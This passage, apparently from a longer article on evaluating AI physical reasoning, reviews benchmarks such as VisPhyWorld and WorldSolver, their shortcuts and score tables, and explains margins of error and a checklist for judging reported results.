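GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a change in almost two-thirds of the normal scenes, so its 10% is less impressive than it looks. Its first two columns differ by about 27 percentage points, the same as Qwen3.8-27B's. Sol was therefore not obviously better at noticing a change, though it was much better at naming it. The wording may have encouraged Sol to report a change, since the question is which aspect "behaves differently from normal Earth physics".

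In another task, Sol recognised kinds of change better than amounts. It was given two videos from the same altered world and had to decide whether a third came from that world too. Sol was right 86% of the time when the third video came from the same world. When the third video had the same kind of change in a different amount, Sol was right only 32% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

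*InfiniteWorld* also has shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues found that answering every estimation question of a given type with the same number would score 58%, more than any of the six models they compared it with. They chose the numbers after looking at the answers, so a model could not have known them in advance. Even so, a score of 50% on that task is poor evidence that a model measured anything in the video.

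### Rebuilding a scene in code

*VisPhyWorld* (Liang, Ku and colleagues, 2026) makes models write down the masses and speeds they assign to objects, which a multiple-choice answer does not show. A model receives two pictures from a video, usually with a list of the objects in the first picture, and writes a program that rebuilds the scene and continues it. The test has 209 scenes, some in two dimensions and some in three.

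In one example, a red ball hits a stack of blocks. The program must specify the ball's position, size, mass and starting speed, the positions of the blocks, and the friction and bounciness. A ready-made physics engine then computes the motion. If the stack stays up when it should fall, a researcher can look in the program for the cause, such as a starting speed that is too low, correct it, and run the program again.

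Liang and colleagues compared the numbers in the models' programs with the true ones:

| | Bounciness | Friction | Mass | Starting speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.25 | 2.59 |
| Average error, GPT-5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.07 |
| Average error, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 1.69 |
| Average error, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 2.39 |

The average error in speed was 65% to 92% of the average true speed. For bounciness, a program that always wrote zero would have an average error of 0.15, slightly lower than any of the models' errors. All three models got gravity exactly right, but only because Earth's gravity is the usual default.

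These errors would have been hard to find by watching the videos. People rated GPT-5's reconstructions 4.33 out of 5 when it used the better of two programming tools. They gave 4.50 to videos from Google's Veo 3.1, which generates pictures directly and has no masses or speeds to check.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on superficial pattern matching. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because two pictures don't always contain the answer. If nothing bounces in the time between them, a person would also have to guess how bouncy the objects are. The errors in speed are stronger evidence, since the distance an object moves between the pictures is a clue to its speed.

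The physics engine also computes much of the motion. When the models had to use drawing tools without one, objects often stood still or passed through one another. *VisPhyWorld* therefore mainly tests whether a model can work out the starting conditions, and much less whether it can compute what happens next.

### Writing the physics

*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write the solver, the part of a simulator that computes each state from the one before. The model is given the scene, the physical values and the code that draws the result.

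A solver can simulate a ball dropped onto a floor with a few lines of code. At each small time step, it adds gravitational acceleration times the length of the step to the ball's downward velocity, then moves the ball by its velocity times the length of the step. When the ball reaches the floor, the solver reverses the velocity and multiplies it by the bounciness. With a bounciness of 0.5, a ball dropped from one metre hits the floor at about 4.4 metres per second, leaves at 2.2 and rises to 25 centimetres. If the code doesn't reverse the velocity, the ball sinks through the floor.

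The 168 actual tasks are much harder. They come from 61 computer graphics papers and include fluids, cloth, hair-like strands and materials that deform permanently. A solver that fails to run scores zero. Otherwise, half the score comes from a vision-language model's rating of 20 frames, and half from calculations that check physical laws, such as whether mass stays constant and solid objects don't overlap. The models aren't given information about which laws these calculations check.

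| | Score | Solvers that ran properly | Tasks with at least 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7% | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.7% | 79% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 17.1% | 38% | 8% |

Much of the gap between models comes from differences in programming rather than physical reasoning. Dividing each model's score by the share of its solvers that ran gives an average for working solvers of about 59% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and 45% for Kimi. This reduces the gap from almost 32 points to 14. A time limit of 30 minutes per task may also have lowered the scores.

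The two leading models had different strengths. Claude Opus 5 scored 60% on cloth and thin shells, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on rods and strands Sol scored 60% and Opus 34%. Such large reversals would be surprising if the scores reflected one general understanding of physics, although each category has at most a few dozen tasks. Sol also rated the frames, including those from its own solvers, but the checks of physical laws don't depend on its ratings.

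### Is writing a simulator cheating?

A model that can run code could take many physics benchmarks, including PHYRE, by writing its own simulator. The 2019 PHYRE paper asks researchers not to use built-in simulators, but that request doesn't cover simulators the model writes itself.

A model that used software to solve a physical problem would show a real ability to solve problems. It has to decide which objects matter, estimate their positions and speeds, write the equations, and notice when the result looks wrong. Similarly, an engineer who uses software to check a bridge is still solving the problem.

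Using a simulator is still a different ability from fast intuitive judgment. The quickest model in *WorldSolver*, Gemini 3.7 Flash, took an average of 2.6 minutes per task, while someone who sees a glass sliding off a tray has less than a second to react. A simulator also needs a number for everything, including masses and friction that a picture may not show, so the model has to make some of them up. As the speeds in *VisPhyWorld* show, exact equations don't help much if the starting values are wrong. For questions like the one about the marbles in the jar, a simulator is unnecessary.

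The score with code is more relevant when choosing a model to help design a machine, while the score without code, or under a strict time limit, matters more for a household robot that has to react quickly. A test that makes writing a simulator optional mixes the two, and a higher score may only mean that one model used a simulator more often.

### How much can a score bear?

Even a well-designed test has a limited number of items, so luck affects the result. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

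1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Test | Items | Score | Margin, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA validation set | 1,838 | 90% | 1.4 points |
| One language in *Global PIQA* | 100 | 90% | 6 points |
| One Physion scenario | 150 | 71% | 7 points |
| *I-PHYRE* | 40 | 80% | 12 points |

A model that scores 80% on *I-PHYRE* could have a true success rate between about 68% and 92% on puzzles of the same kind. Quadrupling the number of items halves the margin of error. On paired tests, the sample size is the number of pairs, not the number of videos.

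If two models answered different items, the margin of error for the difference between their scores is larger than for either score. If they scored 90% and 92% on separate sets, each as large as PIQA's validation set, the two-point difference would have a margin of about 1.9 points, so it would be barely distinguishable from chance.

If both models answered the same items, researchers can ignore the items that both got right or both got wrong. Suppose the models differ on 100 of the 1,838 items, and the better one is right on 68 of these. The difference is again about two points, but luck alone would rarely produce a split as uneven as 68 to 32. Researchers can't make this comparison if developers publish only their totals.

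The formula assumes that the items are independent. The 100 billiards games that GPT-4o-mini won with one repeated shot were effectively a single game, and PHYRE's 100 variants of one template are much less informative than 100 separate designs. The margin also doesn't account for wrong labels, contamination or shortcuts.

### A checklist for a reported result

- Find out which version and subset of the benchmark the researchers used, how many items it has and how they scored the answers. Then work out the margin of error.
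- Compare the score with what guessing would earn under the same rules, and with what a model would earn by always giving the same answer.
- Look for a control without the goal or the video, or with the frames shuffled. If the score barely drops, the model hardly needed what was removed.
- Prefer results that give credit only when a model gets both halves of a matched pair right.
- Check what the model, or a readout added to it, had already learned from: the test items, other variants of the same puzzles, or labelled clips from the same simulator.
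- Check whether the model could run code or use a physics engine, and how much time and how many attempts it had.
- Make sure the human score comes from the same items, and note whether it is an average or a majority vote.
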